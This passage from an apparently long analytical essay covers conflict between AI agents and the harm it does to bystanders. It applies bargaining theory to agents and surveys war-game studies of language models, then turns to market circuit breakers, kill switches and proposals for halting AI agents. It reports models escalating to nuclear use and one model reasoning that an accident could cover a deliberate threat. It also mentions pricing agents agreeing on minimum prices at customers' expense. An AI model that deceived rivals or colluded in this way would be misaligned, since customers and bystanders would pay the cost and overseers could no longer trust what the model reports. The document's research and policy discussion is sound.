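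Geiger and Halfaker have the stronger case about how common bot fights were, because they checked what the edits did. Tsvetkova and colleagues' broader point still holds for the small share of fights that were real. Counts from other filters need the same caution. The North Carolina library's software banned 16,000 addresses in two days, but we can't tell from that how many bots it stopped, since one crawler can use thousands of addresses, or how many readers it wrongly blocked. Researchers can't measure conflict without knowing why each side acted, or spillover without knowing whether anyone else lost something.

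### Blaming the filter or the generator

The filter is to blame when it would block the same people even if nobody tried to evade it, as when detectors misclassified simple English in TOEFL essays as machine-made. The generator or crawler is to blame when people lose access without any filter, as they did when bots overwhelmed Duke's catalogue.

The interaction between filters and generators causes the harm when adaptation on one side leads the other to block more people. This happened with the country bans in North Carolina, which the library imposed after crawlers got around its narrower blocks. In the example of the 50,000 human uploads, the interaction accounts for 1,000 of the 1,500 wrongful blocks, and the filter's original error rate accounts for the other 500.

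That doesn't excuse the platform, which chose to keep stopping 95% of machine uploads when it could have let more through or paid people to check doubtful cases. The North Carolina library eventually protected its catalogue by checking fewer searches more carefully, which was better for readers than banning whole countries.

For outsiders to judge who is shut out, platforms would need to publish the share of human uploads or visits that they wrongly block, with separate figures for groups such as non-native writers and people with older browsers. Platforms can't work out these figures from appeals alone, so they would have to investigate random samples of what their filters block and allow. They would also need to publish how long appeals take and the date of each threshold change, along with the evasion that prompted it.

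A platform could measure the effect of a stricter threshold by keeping the old one for a randomly chosen 1% of uploads. If the old threshold wrongly blocked 1% of human uploads in that group and the new one wrongly blocked 3% of human uploads in the rest, the stricter threshold would be responsible for the difference. The difficulty is telling which uploads or visits are human. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, Wikimedia counted a surge of visits from Brazil in May 2025 as human before discovering that they came from bots. With the bots removed, human visits turned out to have fallen by about 8%.

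## Would more capable agents make peace?

The crawlers and filters at the North Carolina library kept adapting to each other, but they never negotiated. More capable agents could negotiate, and would usually have a reason to, because fighting uses up resources that the two sides could share instead. States have the same reason to avoid war, but sometimes fight anyway. Political scientists' explanations for this help predict when capable agents would settle.

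### Why there is usually a deal to be made

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 whoever wins. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting.

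If A's chance of winning is p and the two sides' costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, as fractions of the prize, possible deals give A between p − c_A and p + c_B. Greater strength on one side moves this range but doesn't remove it. If A's chance were 0.9 and each side's costs were 0.1, the range would be 80 to 100 percent of the prize.

The result assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. The program on Anthropic's shared server could end up in only one language, which seems to rule out a compromise. But Fearon thinks few disputes are indivisible, because the sides can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

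The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting can disappear if they disagree about their strength. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, it expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting and demands at least that much. If B puts A's chance at 0.5, B expects 50 − 10 = 40 and offers A at most 60. No deal exists, because their estimates differ by 30 points and they would lose only 20 in total by fighting. If each side would lose 20 instead, A would accept 60 and B would offer up to 70.

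### Where bystanders come in

As in the earlier contest model, the bystanders' loss does not affect what the agents do. A still demands 70 and B still offers 60 whether bystanders lose 500 or 5,000.

Making A and B pay even a small part of this loss could prevent the fight. If each had to pay 6, A's demand would fall to 64 and B's offer would rise to 66. The same would happen if each agent cared enough about bystanders to count 6 of their loss as its own.

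Deals are harder to reach when fighting costs little. If fighting costs each side only 1, the range in the original example shrinks to between 59 and 61, and A and B can't make a deal if their estimates differ by more than two percentage points. Software can often fight at very little cost to its owner, as ticket bots and crawlers do when they flood a server.

Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders benefit while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, although he considers such wars very important in practice. An owner whose agents fight over a server that other people depend on is in much the same position as those leaders.

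Peace can also harm bystanders. When A and B disagreed about their strength, A wanted 70 and B wanted to keep 40, a total of 110, but there was only 100 to divide. If a truce lets them take another 20 from their customers, A can have 75 and B can have 45, which both prefer to fighting. The customers would be better off with the fight if it cost them less than 20. Anthropic's pricing agents made this kind of peace when they agreed on minimum prices.

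### Better predictions and secret information

Jesse Clifton, who later co-wrote Hammond and colleagues' report, applied this theory to AI in a 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. He asked how advanced AI systems could fail to reach agreements that would benefit all of them, and what would make their promises and threats credible. Hammond and colleagues also list private information and commitment problems among the main causes of conflict between agents.

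Better prediction would help when both sides have the same facts but reason about them differently. Two accurate forecasters would both put A's chance of winning close to 0.6, and they could agree on a split. Fearon suspected that limited reasoning may cause more disagreements about strength than secret information does. If secret information were the main cause, a leader who saw a rival bargain hard should conclude that the rival was stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis.

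Prediction does less to prevent conflict when one side has a secret and a reason to keep it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's boasts, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

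Even agents that agree on their chances of winning can fight if one doesn't know the other's cost of fighting. Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and both know that A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and that fighting would cost A 10. B's cost is equally likely to be 10 or 35, and only B knows which. A makes one final demand. If A asks for 70, B accepts in either case. If A asks for 95, B accepts when its cost is 35 and fights when its cost is 10, so A gets 95 half the time and an average of 50 the other half. That averages 72.5, so A does better by demanding 95 and risking a fight. B can't prevent the fight by announcing that its cost is 10, because it would have the same reason to say so if its cost were 35.

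### Reading the other side's code

Software might be able to prove such things. If A could inspect B's code and learn its true cost, A would demand 70 when that cost is 10 and 95 when it is 35, and they would never fight. A's average would rise to 82.5. B would gain nothing, because it ends up with 30 in the first case and 5 in the second with or without the inspection. B has no reason to allow the inspection unless A pays for it or somebody requires it, even though bystanders might benefit enormously.

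Inspection could also expose a plan that works only if it is secret. To avoid this, a trusted third party could examine both agents and report only each agent's chance of winning. That party would have to be good at judging AI systems, which are hard to interpret and whose abilities are hard to measure.

A rival could instead run a copy of an agent to see what it does. With today's language models, this would give odds rather than a definite answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, five times per question, what a state should do in invented crises. For 24% of the questions about escalation, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models ran at a setting that allows a lot of randomness, and a less random setting would probably make them more consistent.

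### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides with no secrets from each other can still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel. With no sheriff to stop them, each may shoot first for fear that the other will.

The same problem arises in the example if attacking first is a big advantage. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A needs at least 65 to give up its chance to strike first, but B will give it at most 55. Both would do better with a 60 to 40 split than with an open fight, but at least one of them would break it. Fearon doubts that advantages this large often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they more often narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes disagreements and secrets more dangerous. On a shared server, the first agent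 to lock the others out may win immediately, so the advantage of attacking first could be larger there than in most wars.

Changes in strength create another commitment problem. Suppose A and B compete for a prize of 100 this year and another next year, and whoever wins a war takes both. A's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.9 next year. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130, where 10 is what it loses by fighting. If B waits, A will be strong enough to demand all of next year's prize, so B can get at most 100, even if A gives up everything this year. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 140 and A 60 over the two years. But A would have to hand over 40 next year, when B could no longer force it to. B therefore attacks now, even if A never planned to attack.

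Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this problem would be especially severe between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power, because the systems' abilities could grow quickly and in sudden jumps. Goldstein proposes capping those increases. The argument also applies to two rival AI systems if one is about to receive a much better model. Highly capable agents might keep the peace once their relative strength settles, but agents that keep overtaking each other would have more reason to strike early.

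Readable code might solve some commitment problems. A could run a program that is certain to hand over 40 next year, and let B check it. B would need to know that A was actually running this program and that A's owner couldn't replace it. Hammond and colleagues list mutual simulation and transparency as a research direction, but also list limits on agents' power to commit themselves, because an agent that can make a binding promise can also make a binding threat. If A locks itself into fighting unless it gets at least 69, and B locks itself into giving up no more than 51, they will fight even though any split that gave A between 50 and 70 would have been better for both than fighting.

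### Limits that protect civilians

When two sides do fight, bystanders depend on them to limit the damage. Goldstein argues that such limits need focal points, similarities that each side notices and expects the other to respect. States can agree to spare each other's civilians and cities because both have them. An AI system may have no civilians, cities or territory of its own, so it would have less to gain from such an agreement.

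Goldstein writes about a war between AI and humanity, but two AI systems fighting each other could have a similar problem. They might easily agree to spare each other's data centres, since both have them, and still have no reason to spare a town's water supply. Systems fighting for human governments would have such a reason, because each government has citizens whom the other side could hurt. People in a neutral country would have less protection, since their government would not be part of any such agreement.

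### Wars that nobody chose

These explanations all assume that somebody decides to fight. The defence analyst Paul Scharre warned of a "flash war" like the one in Critch's story, in which automated forces turn a small incident or error into a war before people can intervene. The name comes from the flash crash, but nobody can halt two armies the way an exchange can pause trading for everyone.

People need time to find a way out of a crisis. The recordings of President Kennedy's meetings with his advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis cover 43 hours. Two AI agents taking turns, making one move a second between them, could make more than 150,000 moves in that time.

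No flash war has happened. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that language models could still influence those decisions through the assessments and options that reach leaders. The danger of a flash war is probably greater with cyberattacks and conventional weapons than with nuclear weapons.

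Researchers have used war games to study how language models might behave in such a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models played invented nations. Most of them escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

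### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more detailed simulation, with 21 games and 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

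At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

The simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and only the affected model knew that this was a mistake. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Gemini was the only model that deliberately started an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 started one twice, both times because an accident made its choice more extreme.

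A model could have said its action was an accident, but an aggressor could make the same excuse. Some models saw an advantage in keeping quiet, and Claude reasoned that an accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. An honest apology is therefore hard to believe, as Japan's claims about its army would have been in 1904.

The models' forecasts don't support the hope that better prediction brings peace. Claude predicted its opponents most accurately, with an average error of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, and it also used tactical nuclear weapons most often, in 86% of its games. GPT-5.2's average error was 97 points, and it used them in 64% of its games. Gemini's average error was 149 points, and it used them in 79%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Claude clearly used its understanding of its opponents to beat them.

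Playing against a copy of itself didn't reliably make a model peaceful either. Claude's game against itself turned nuclear by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. However, the scenarios were different, with Claude's about a rising power challenging a declining one and GPT-5.2's about keeping allies.

### How much the set-up decides

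The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more extreme action, and a side that gained enough territory won. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after either side had used a nuclear weapon. The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models read that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another, that allies would defect if they backed down.

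The game also left out most of what makes peace attractive in Fearon's account. One side's gain in territory was always the other's loss, and the models couldn't agree on a split that counted as a good result for both. Fighting wore down each side's forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect the score.

Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same prompts, so the prompts can't fully explain their behavior. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight, and its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on the same scale. Payne suspects that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance.

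Touchent (2026) used a much simpler test in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. A model advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. Touchent deliberately left civilians and ethics out of the prompt. In one version, the country was certain to win without a nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 recommended a strike in all 30 English runs of that version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

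Some of Sonnet's answers mentioned moral or human costs anyway. In English, it launched in one of the 13 runs where it mentioned them and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. When Touchent gave it the same prompt in Japanese, it mentioned such costs more often and never launched. These results fit the bargaining model, in which bystanders' losses matter only if a contestant counts them, but they don't prove that thinking about victims caused the restraint.

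Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. Their questions offered a choice between no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force, with no scoring. Each of the eight models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8–22%.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, launched in every English run of Touchent's test, and recommended a nuclear strike in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. These rates aren't directly comparable, because a whole game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even so, they differ so much that we can't use any of them to estimate how often the model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

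A fixed list of actions can also hide a model's willingness to make a deal. Jensen and colleagues repeated a few questions and let the models reject the list and propose something else. On arms control, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

### Testing whether capability brings peace

The evidence on capability is thin and mixed. Anthropic's newer models were more likely to end the fight over the shared server in a truce. But in Touchent's results for the Claude family, the launch rate doesn't fall steadily as the models get stronger. Averaged over three English scenarios, it was 17% for Haiku, the smallest model, 77% for Sonnet and 30% for Opus, the largest. Haiku was also from a slightly earlier generation than the other two.

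A better test would put models of increasing ability in the same contest, with a real penalty for fighting and a chance to negotiate a split. If fights fell from 40% of games with a weak model to 20% with a strong one, researchers would need about 80 games per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They should also vary the wording of the prompts, since a result that held under only one wording would be weak evidence about capability.

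Researchers could also find out why the fights became rarer by varying the games. In some, both sides would have all the facts, in others each would have a secret, and in others neither could be held to its promises. If stronger models fought less only when they had all the facts, better reasoning would be helping but wouldn't have solved the problems of secrets and unenforceable promises. Adding inspection or enforceable agreements to those games would test whether these measures could solve them. Some games should also pair a strong model with a weak one, or upgrade one side partway through, because real rivals won't improve at the same pace.

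The score should count bystanders' losses separately from the contestants'. If stronger agents fought half as often but each fight did three times as much damage to bystanders, they would lose 50% more overall. Researchers would also need to record bystanders' losses under each truce, since two agents could avoid every fight by agreeing to raise their customers' prices, and a count of fights would miss that harm.

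## Do circuit breakers and kill switches protect outsiders?

Agents that can't settle a fight may still do less damage if something stops them early enough. Stock exchanges have the longest experience with this. Since 1988, American exchanges have had circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone once prices fall by a set amount. A kill switch stops only one agent or one firm's agents.

### From the 1987 crash to today's thresholds

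On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. Many funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling more futures the further prices fell. President Reagan appointed a task force to find the causes, and it recommended circuit breakers, mainly to give traders time to find out what was going on.

The first thresholds were set in points on the Dow. On 27 October 1997 trading paused after a fall of 350 points. It resumed half an hour later, and within about 25 minutes the day's fall had reached the next threshold, 550 points, which closed the market for the day. By then 550 points was only about 7% of the index, and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC, thought the closure unnecessary. The exchanges later switched to percentages, and until 2013, according to the SEC, the thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow.

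Those thresholds did not protect small investors in the flash crash of May 2010. The Dow never fell much more than 9% below the previous day's close, so trading continued even while some shares sold for a penny.

The present thresholds are lower and use the S&P 500, which covers more companies. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) sets out the rules. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous close stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The halts also cover trades made off the exchanges, so traders cannot avoid them by trading elsewhere.

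### A share at $50

An index can stay steady while one share collapses. After the 2010 crash the exchanges tried pausing single shares that had moved too far, and in 2013 they replaced those pauses with price bands, as the NYSE explains. The bands prevent the bad trades that used to trigger a pause.

Each band extends a certain percentage above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes, according to FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*. Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* gives the percentage as normally 5% for shares in the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000 that cost more than $3. Such a share with an average price of $50 may therefore trade between $47.50 and $52.50.

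Suppose the lowest offer to sell drops to $47.50 and nobody accepts it. Under the LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint "limit up-limit down" scheme, this is a limit state. If buyers take all the offers at $47.50 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel them, trading continues. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can add another five. Nobody can trade with a bid below $47.50 in the meantime, so the one-cent placeholder bids that filled small investors' orders in 2010 would be harmless.

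The band helps a saver with a stop-loss order at $48. Without it, the shares might sell at $30 if buyers disappear for a few seconds. With it, they sell at $47.50 or better, or the order waits until trading resumes. But the band doesn't protect the saver from bad news. If the company has just lost its biggest customer, the shares may reopen at $40, and the saver gets that price.

The 5% limit also does little to stop a slow fall. A share that loses 1% a minute stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it never reaches the limit. After an hour it has lost 45% of its value without triggering a pause in trading.

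The *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to change the width of the price bands. The exchanges, which run the LULD scheme and so aren't neutral judges of it, told the SEC in 2026 that it had reduced the harm from sudden price moves and mistaken trades. Some of them plan to trade shares overnight from 6 December 2026, and the SEC has approved price bands for those hours too. The bands may matter more at night, when there are likely to be fewer buyers.

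### Three tests

The price bands worked poorly on 24 August 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening after heavy losses in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, trading in many of the baskets' shares had paused or not yet begun, so the firms couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and some stopped buying.

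One large fund that held the shares of the S&P 500 traded about 26% below its previous close, though the index itself was never down much more than 5%. The bands limited each step of such a fall, but every reopening set a new reference price. A fund that reopened too low could also hit the upper band as it recovered. People whose stop-loss orders sold these funds lost money partly because of pauses meant to protect them. The exchanges have since changed how shares reopen, to give buyers more time to come forward.

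The market-wide breaker worked more smoothly in March 2020, when the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days as the coronavirus spread. Trading stopped for 15 minutes each time, and the index never reached the 13% threshold. It ended those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

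It is hard to tell whether the trading halts of March 2020 helped, because nobody knows how the same days would have gone without them. The pandemic, rather than trading programs reacting to one another, caused the falls. The episode is therefore better evidence that a halt can be harmless than that it can stop a feedback loop.

China had the opposite experience. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a breaker on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. A move of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening. A couple of minutes after trading resumed, it was down 7%, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

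The two Chinese thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, compared with 6 in the United States, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry. However, the breaker wasn't the only cause of the falls. The CSI 300 dropped another 6% on 26 January, when no breaker was in place, and it lost about a fifth of its value over the month.

### Do people rush to sell before a halt?

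China's regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which prices move towards a threshold because people hurry to trade before a halt. Suppose the index is down 6% and a fund needs to raise cash today. Selling now means accepting a price 0.5% worse than it could get by waiting. But waiting carries a 50% chance of a halt that would cost the fund 2%, which is an average cost of 1%. The fund therefore sells now, which makes a halt more likely and gives the next fund a stronger reason to sell.

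The evidence for this magnet effect is mixed. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) studied the New York Stock Exchange around the halts of October 1997 and argued that trading sped up as the market neared the threshold. Cho and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where each share had a daily limit in both directions. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak signs of acceleration towards the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a crash. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction. The Spanish result fits the example, because a fund stuck for five minutes has much less reason to panic than one stuck until tomorrow.

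The March 2020 trading halts are weaker evidence than they seem about whether traders rush to trade before a halt. Three of the four came within minutes of the opening, which left hardly any time for a rush. Traders had hours to anticipate only the halt on 18 March, which came at about 1 p.m.

A halt may also fail to calm trading afterwards. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared trading halts in individual stocks in New York with similar periods when trading continued. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230% higher than after the comparison periods, and prices were 50% to 115% more volatile. But exchanges often halted trading because a company was about to announce news, which may have caused much of the difference.

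Researchers could use the 15-second rule to test today's pauses. Some shares leave the limit state after 14 seconds and keep trading, while others just miss the cutoff and pause for five minutes. If researchers compared many such pairs and found that prices recovered equally well in both groups, the pause would be giving little protection to savers with stop-loss orders. If more buyers returned after the pause, it would be working as intended.

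### An emergency rule that took money from the winners

Cryptocurrency exchanges usually let trading continue through a crash and use other emergency rules. Many of their customers put down only a small deposit to trade contracts that pay out the change in a coin's price. One side of each contract gains when the price rises, and the other gains when it falls. If the losing side's deposit runs out, the exchange's software closes that side's position.

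On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within a day. On some exchanges the losers' deposits and the exchange's reserve could not cover what the winners were owed, so the software began closing winning positions early, a process called auto-deleveraging. It usually starts with the positions that have the largest profits and the smallest deposits relative to their size.

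Suppose one customer bets that a coin will rise from $100 and puts down $10. The price falls to $80 before the exchange can find a buyer for the position. The customer has lost $20 but can pay only $10. If the exchange's reserve is empty, it closes another customer's winning bet as though the price were $90, and that person receives $10 instead of $20.

The rule is hardest on people who were trying to limit their risk. Someone who owns a coin may bet on a fall so that a gain on the bet offsets any loss on the coin. Once the exchange closes the bet, they are no longer protected. If the coin falls from $100 to $70 and the exchange closes the bet at $90, they lose $30 on the coin and gain $10 on the bet, for a net loss of $20. If the price instead recovers to $95 after the bet is closed, they end up $5 ahead. The rule therefore doesn't always lose them money, but it exposes them to the risk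 they placed the bet to avoid.

These people chose to trade on an exchange whose rules allowed this, so they aren't pure bystanders. But the rule made them pay part of the cost for traders who had borrowed heavily to bet on rising prices, which they hadn't done themselves. The rule also kept the exchanges solvent, which protected other customers. The software involved followed fixed rules and was much simpler than a language model.

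### Stopping a single firm

Some controls apply to one firm at a time. A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it leaves the firm if, for example, the order is too large or would take the firm's total holdings above a cap. An American rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have such limits. European rules also require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

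Limits can stop a faulty agent sooner than a kill switch because they don't depend on a person to act. If the agent sends 1,000 orders a second and someone takes a minute to press the kill switch, 60,000 orders go out. A cap of 5,000 orders stops it after five seconds. Knight Capital's faulty software cost the firm about $10 million a minute in 2012, so even a fairly high limit would have saved most of the money.

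Circuit breakers and kill switches do little about a crash that no single firm causes. Kill switches can also make the market more fragile, even as they protect each firm that uses them. The firms whose software stopped trading during the 2010 crash were, in effect, using kill switches, and together they left small investors with no one to sell to.

A kill switch can also disrupt services that people rely on. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities. Some worried that shutting down a faulty system could also hold up payments across the financial system. They also discussed whether agents might act too fast for kill switches and circuit breakers to stop them in time. Some members asked whether AI posed any danger that ordinary trading algorithms didn't. Others pointed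 out that AI systems can respond differently to the same situation, which makes it harder to predict when a firm will need the switch.

### Halts for AI models

For some years the Bank of England focused on controls inside each firm. Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if their AI systems caused trouble, and the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus*, from April 2025, relied on banks and insurers to manage the risks of using AI in their main decisions. Computer Weekly reports that in January 2026 a committee of MPs accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to serious harm.

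Breeden went further in a June 2026 speech, arguing that regulators' rules were not built for autonomous agents and that having a human approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. She was now concerned with whether anyone could observe and contain what the models did together, as well as whether each firm could use its models well. She said the possibilities the Bank was exploring included market-wide guardrails, which she compared to circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Another possibility was to build public goals, such as stable markets, into the agents' objectives.

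In practice, such a breaker would probably have to react to prices or to a sudden surge in orders, as existing ones do. A rule that acts when prices fall by 7% only has to measure prices, but a rule that acts when faulty AI is to blame has to find the cause within seconds. American regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 2010 crash. There may also be no fault to find, since the Bank's committee accepts, according to Business Quarter, that agents could drain money from banks or markets while each works exactly as intended.

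Stopping only the AI agents might worsen a shortage of buyers. Suppose that people and agents together want to sell 1,200 shares near the current price and buy 1,000, leaving 200 shares without a buyer. If agents account for 700 of the sales and 900 of the purchases, switching them off leaves people trying to sell 500 shares and buy 100, so 400 shares have no buyer near that price.

The Bank of England has not settled on a design for a circuit breaker or kill switch. The July edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) asks whether regulators have the information and the "intervention mechanisms" to contain what agents do collectively. It describes Project Logos, in which the Bank and others watch language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. A simulation like this could test a circuit breaker before anyone depended on it, by running the same crash with and without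 a halt and comparing small investors' losses. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The November edition of the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

There is still some time to decide. Business Quarter reports on a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Of the firms that answered in full, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The committee wants safeguards to increase as firms give their agents more authority.

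### Choosing what to stop, and for how long

The existing measures differ mainly in what triggers them, how much trading they stop, how long they last and who decides that trading can resume.

| Measure | Trigger | What stops | How long | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide breaker | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | All trading in listed shares | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | The exchanges, on a fixed schedule |
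| US price band | 15 seconds at the limit | One share | 5 minutes, with extensions | The share's main exchange |
| China, January 2016 | CSI 300 moves 5% or 7% | All share trading | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 7% | The exchanges, on a fixed schedule |
| Firm's kill switch | The firm's own limit, or a decision by its staff | One firm's orders | As long as the firm chooses | The firm |

A trading halt that covers only part of the market can leave problems elsewhere unresolved, as the five-second pause in futures trading did in 2010. It can also make those problems worse, as in August 2015, when pausing trading in some shares made it harder to price the funds that held them.

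How long a trading halt should last depends on who has to act during it. Five seconds is enough for software to replace its orders, but not for a pension manager who needs to phone a colleague. Even 15 minutes won't help a saver who is at work and doesn't know that anything has happened, so savers gain only if the halt brings back professional buyers.

The power to restart matters most with kill switches, because a firm losing money every minute may switch its agents back on before it understands the fault. An outside authority would be more cautious but may know less about the software. If many firms' agents ran on the same faulty model, the company that supplied it might be the only one able to fix it. British law lets regulators oversee outside suppliers that the financial system depends on. According to Insurance Journal, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained in April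 2026 that nobody was using those powers, and the government expected to choose the first suppliers to oversee by the end of the year.

### Agents with no exchange

An exchange can halt trading because every order has to pass through its computers. It doesn't need the traders' consent, or even to know which of them are software. It can measure the trouble by the price alone, and it has legal authority to act. Halting is also fairly safe, because investors keep their shares during a 15-minute pause.

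Few of these conditions hold for agents on the open internet. The owner of a single server can pause everyone's requests, which would have ended the flood in Anthropic's job-queue test. But no one runs all the booking sites that agents might use, and there is no agreed threshold for when a contest becomes dangerous. The Bank's committee notes that even financial firms will need to work out which agent started a transaction, whom it represented and what it was allowed to do. Some researchers would rather confine agents to "sandbox economies", enclosed markets where someone has this kind of control.

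If only one site's owner halts activity, the agents can move to other sites. Suppose four booking sites can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 80. One owner notices a bidding war and halts their site. Its traffic spreads evenly over the other three, which now receive about 107 requests a second each, and all three fail. A person trying to book a room by hand could use any of the four sites before the halt, and now can't use any. American share trading avoids this problem because its market-wide circuit breaker halts every exchange at once.

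Stopping an agent halfway through a task can do damage too. An agent rebooking a family's holiday may have cancelled one hotel but not yet booked the next, and an agent moving a database may have deleted half of the old copy. Designers can reduce this danger by letting agents finish or undo their current step, but agents in conflict could use the extra time to keep fighting.

### The people a halt hurts

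A trading halt harms some people even when it works. Someone who must sell shares today to pay for a house may have to borrow the money or lose the house. Someone whose order is delayed by a five-minute pause may get a worse price.

Whether a circuit breaker benefits outsiders depends on how often its halts prevent a crash. Suppose each halt costs outsiders $50,000 in delays, and each one that prevents a crash saves them $1 million. If one halt in ten prevents a crash, ten halts cost $500,000 and save $1 million. If only one in 40 does, 40 halts cost $2 million and save $1 million, so outsiders would be better off without the breaker. A lower threshold for halting prevents more crashes but also causes more needless halts.

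These totals don't show who is harmed. A trading firm can usually wait 15 minutes, and many firms can trade in other markets, but a clinic's patients have less choice. If a breaker stops every booking agent at nine in the morning, a patient with an urgent problem can't get an appointment until the agents restart, unless the clinic has kept a phone line and a receptionist who can change the calendar by hand.

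## Can rules of interaction prevent the fight?

A protocol can make a contest less harmful from the start, unlike a circuit breaker. The internet has depended on this kind of shared rule since the late 1980s, when engineers had to stop computers from overloading it.

### Slowing down when data goes missing

In October 1986, the connection between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California's Berkeley campus, 400 yards away, slowed from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) traced such collapses partly to how computers reacted to delays. Computers send data in small packets. When a packet was slow to arrive, the sender often treated it as lost and sent another copy. The copies added to the traffic and delayed more packets.

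Jacobson and a colleague, Mike Karels, rewrote the software so that a sender raises its rate by a small fixed amount at a time while its packets keep arriving, and halves the rate when a packet goes missing.

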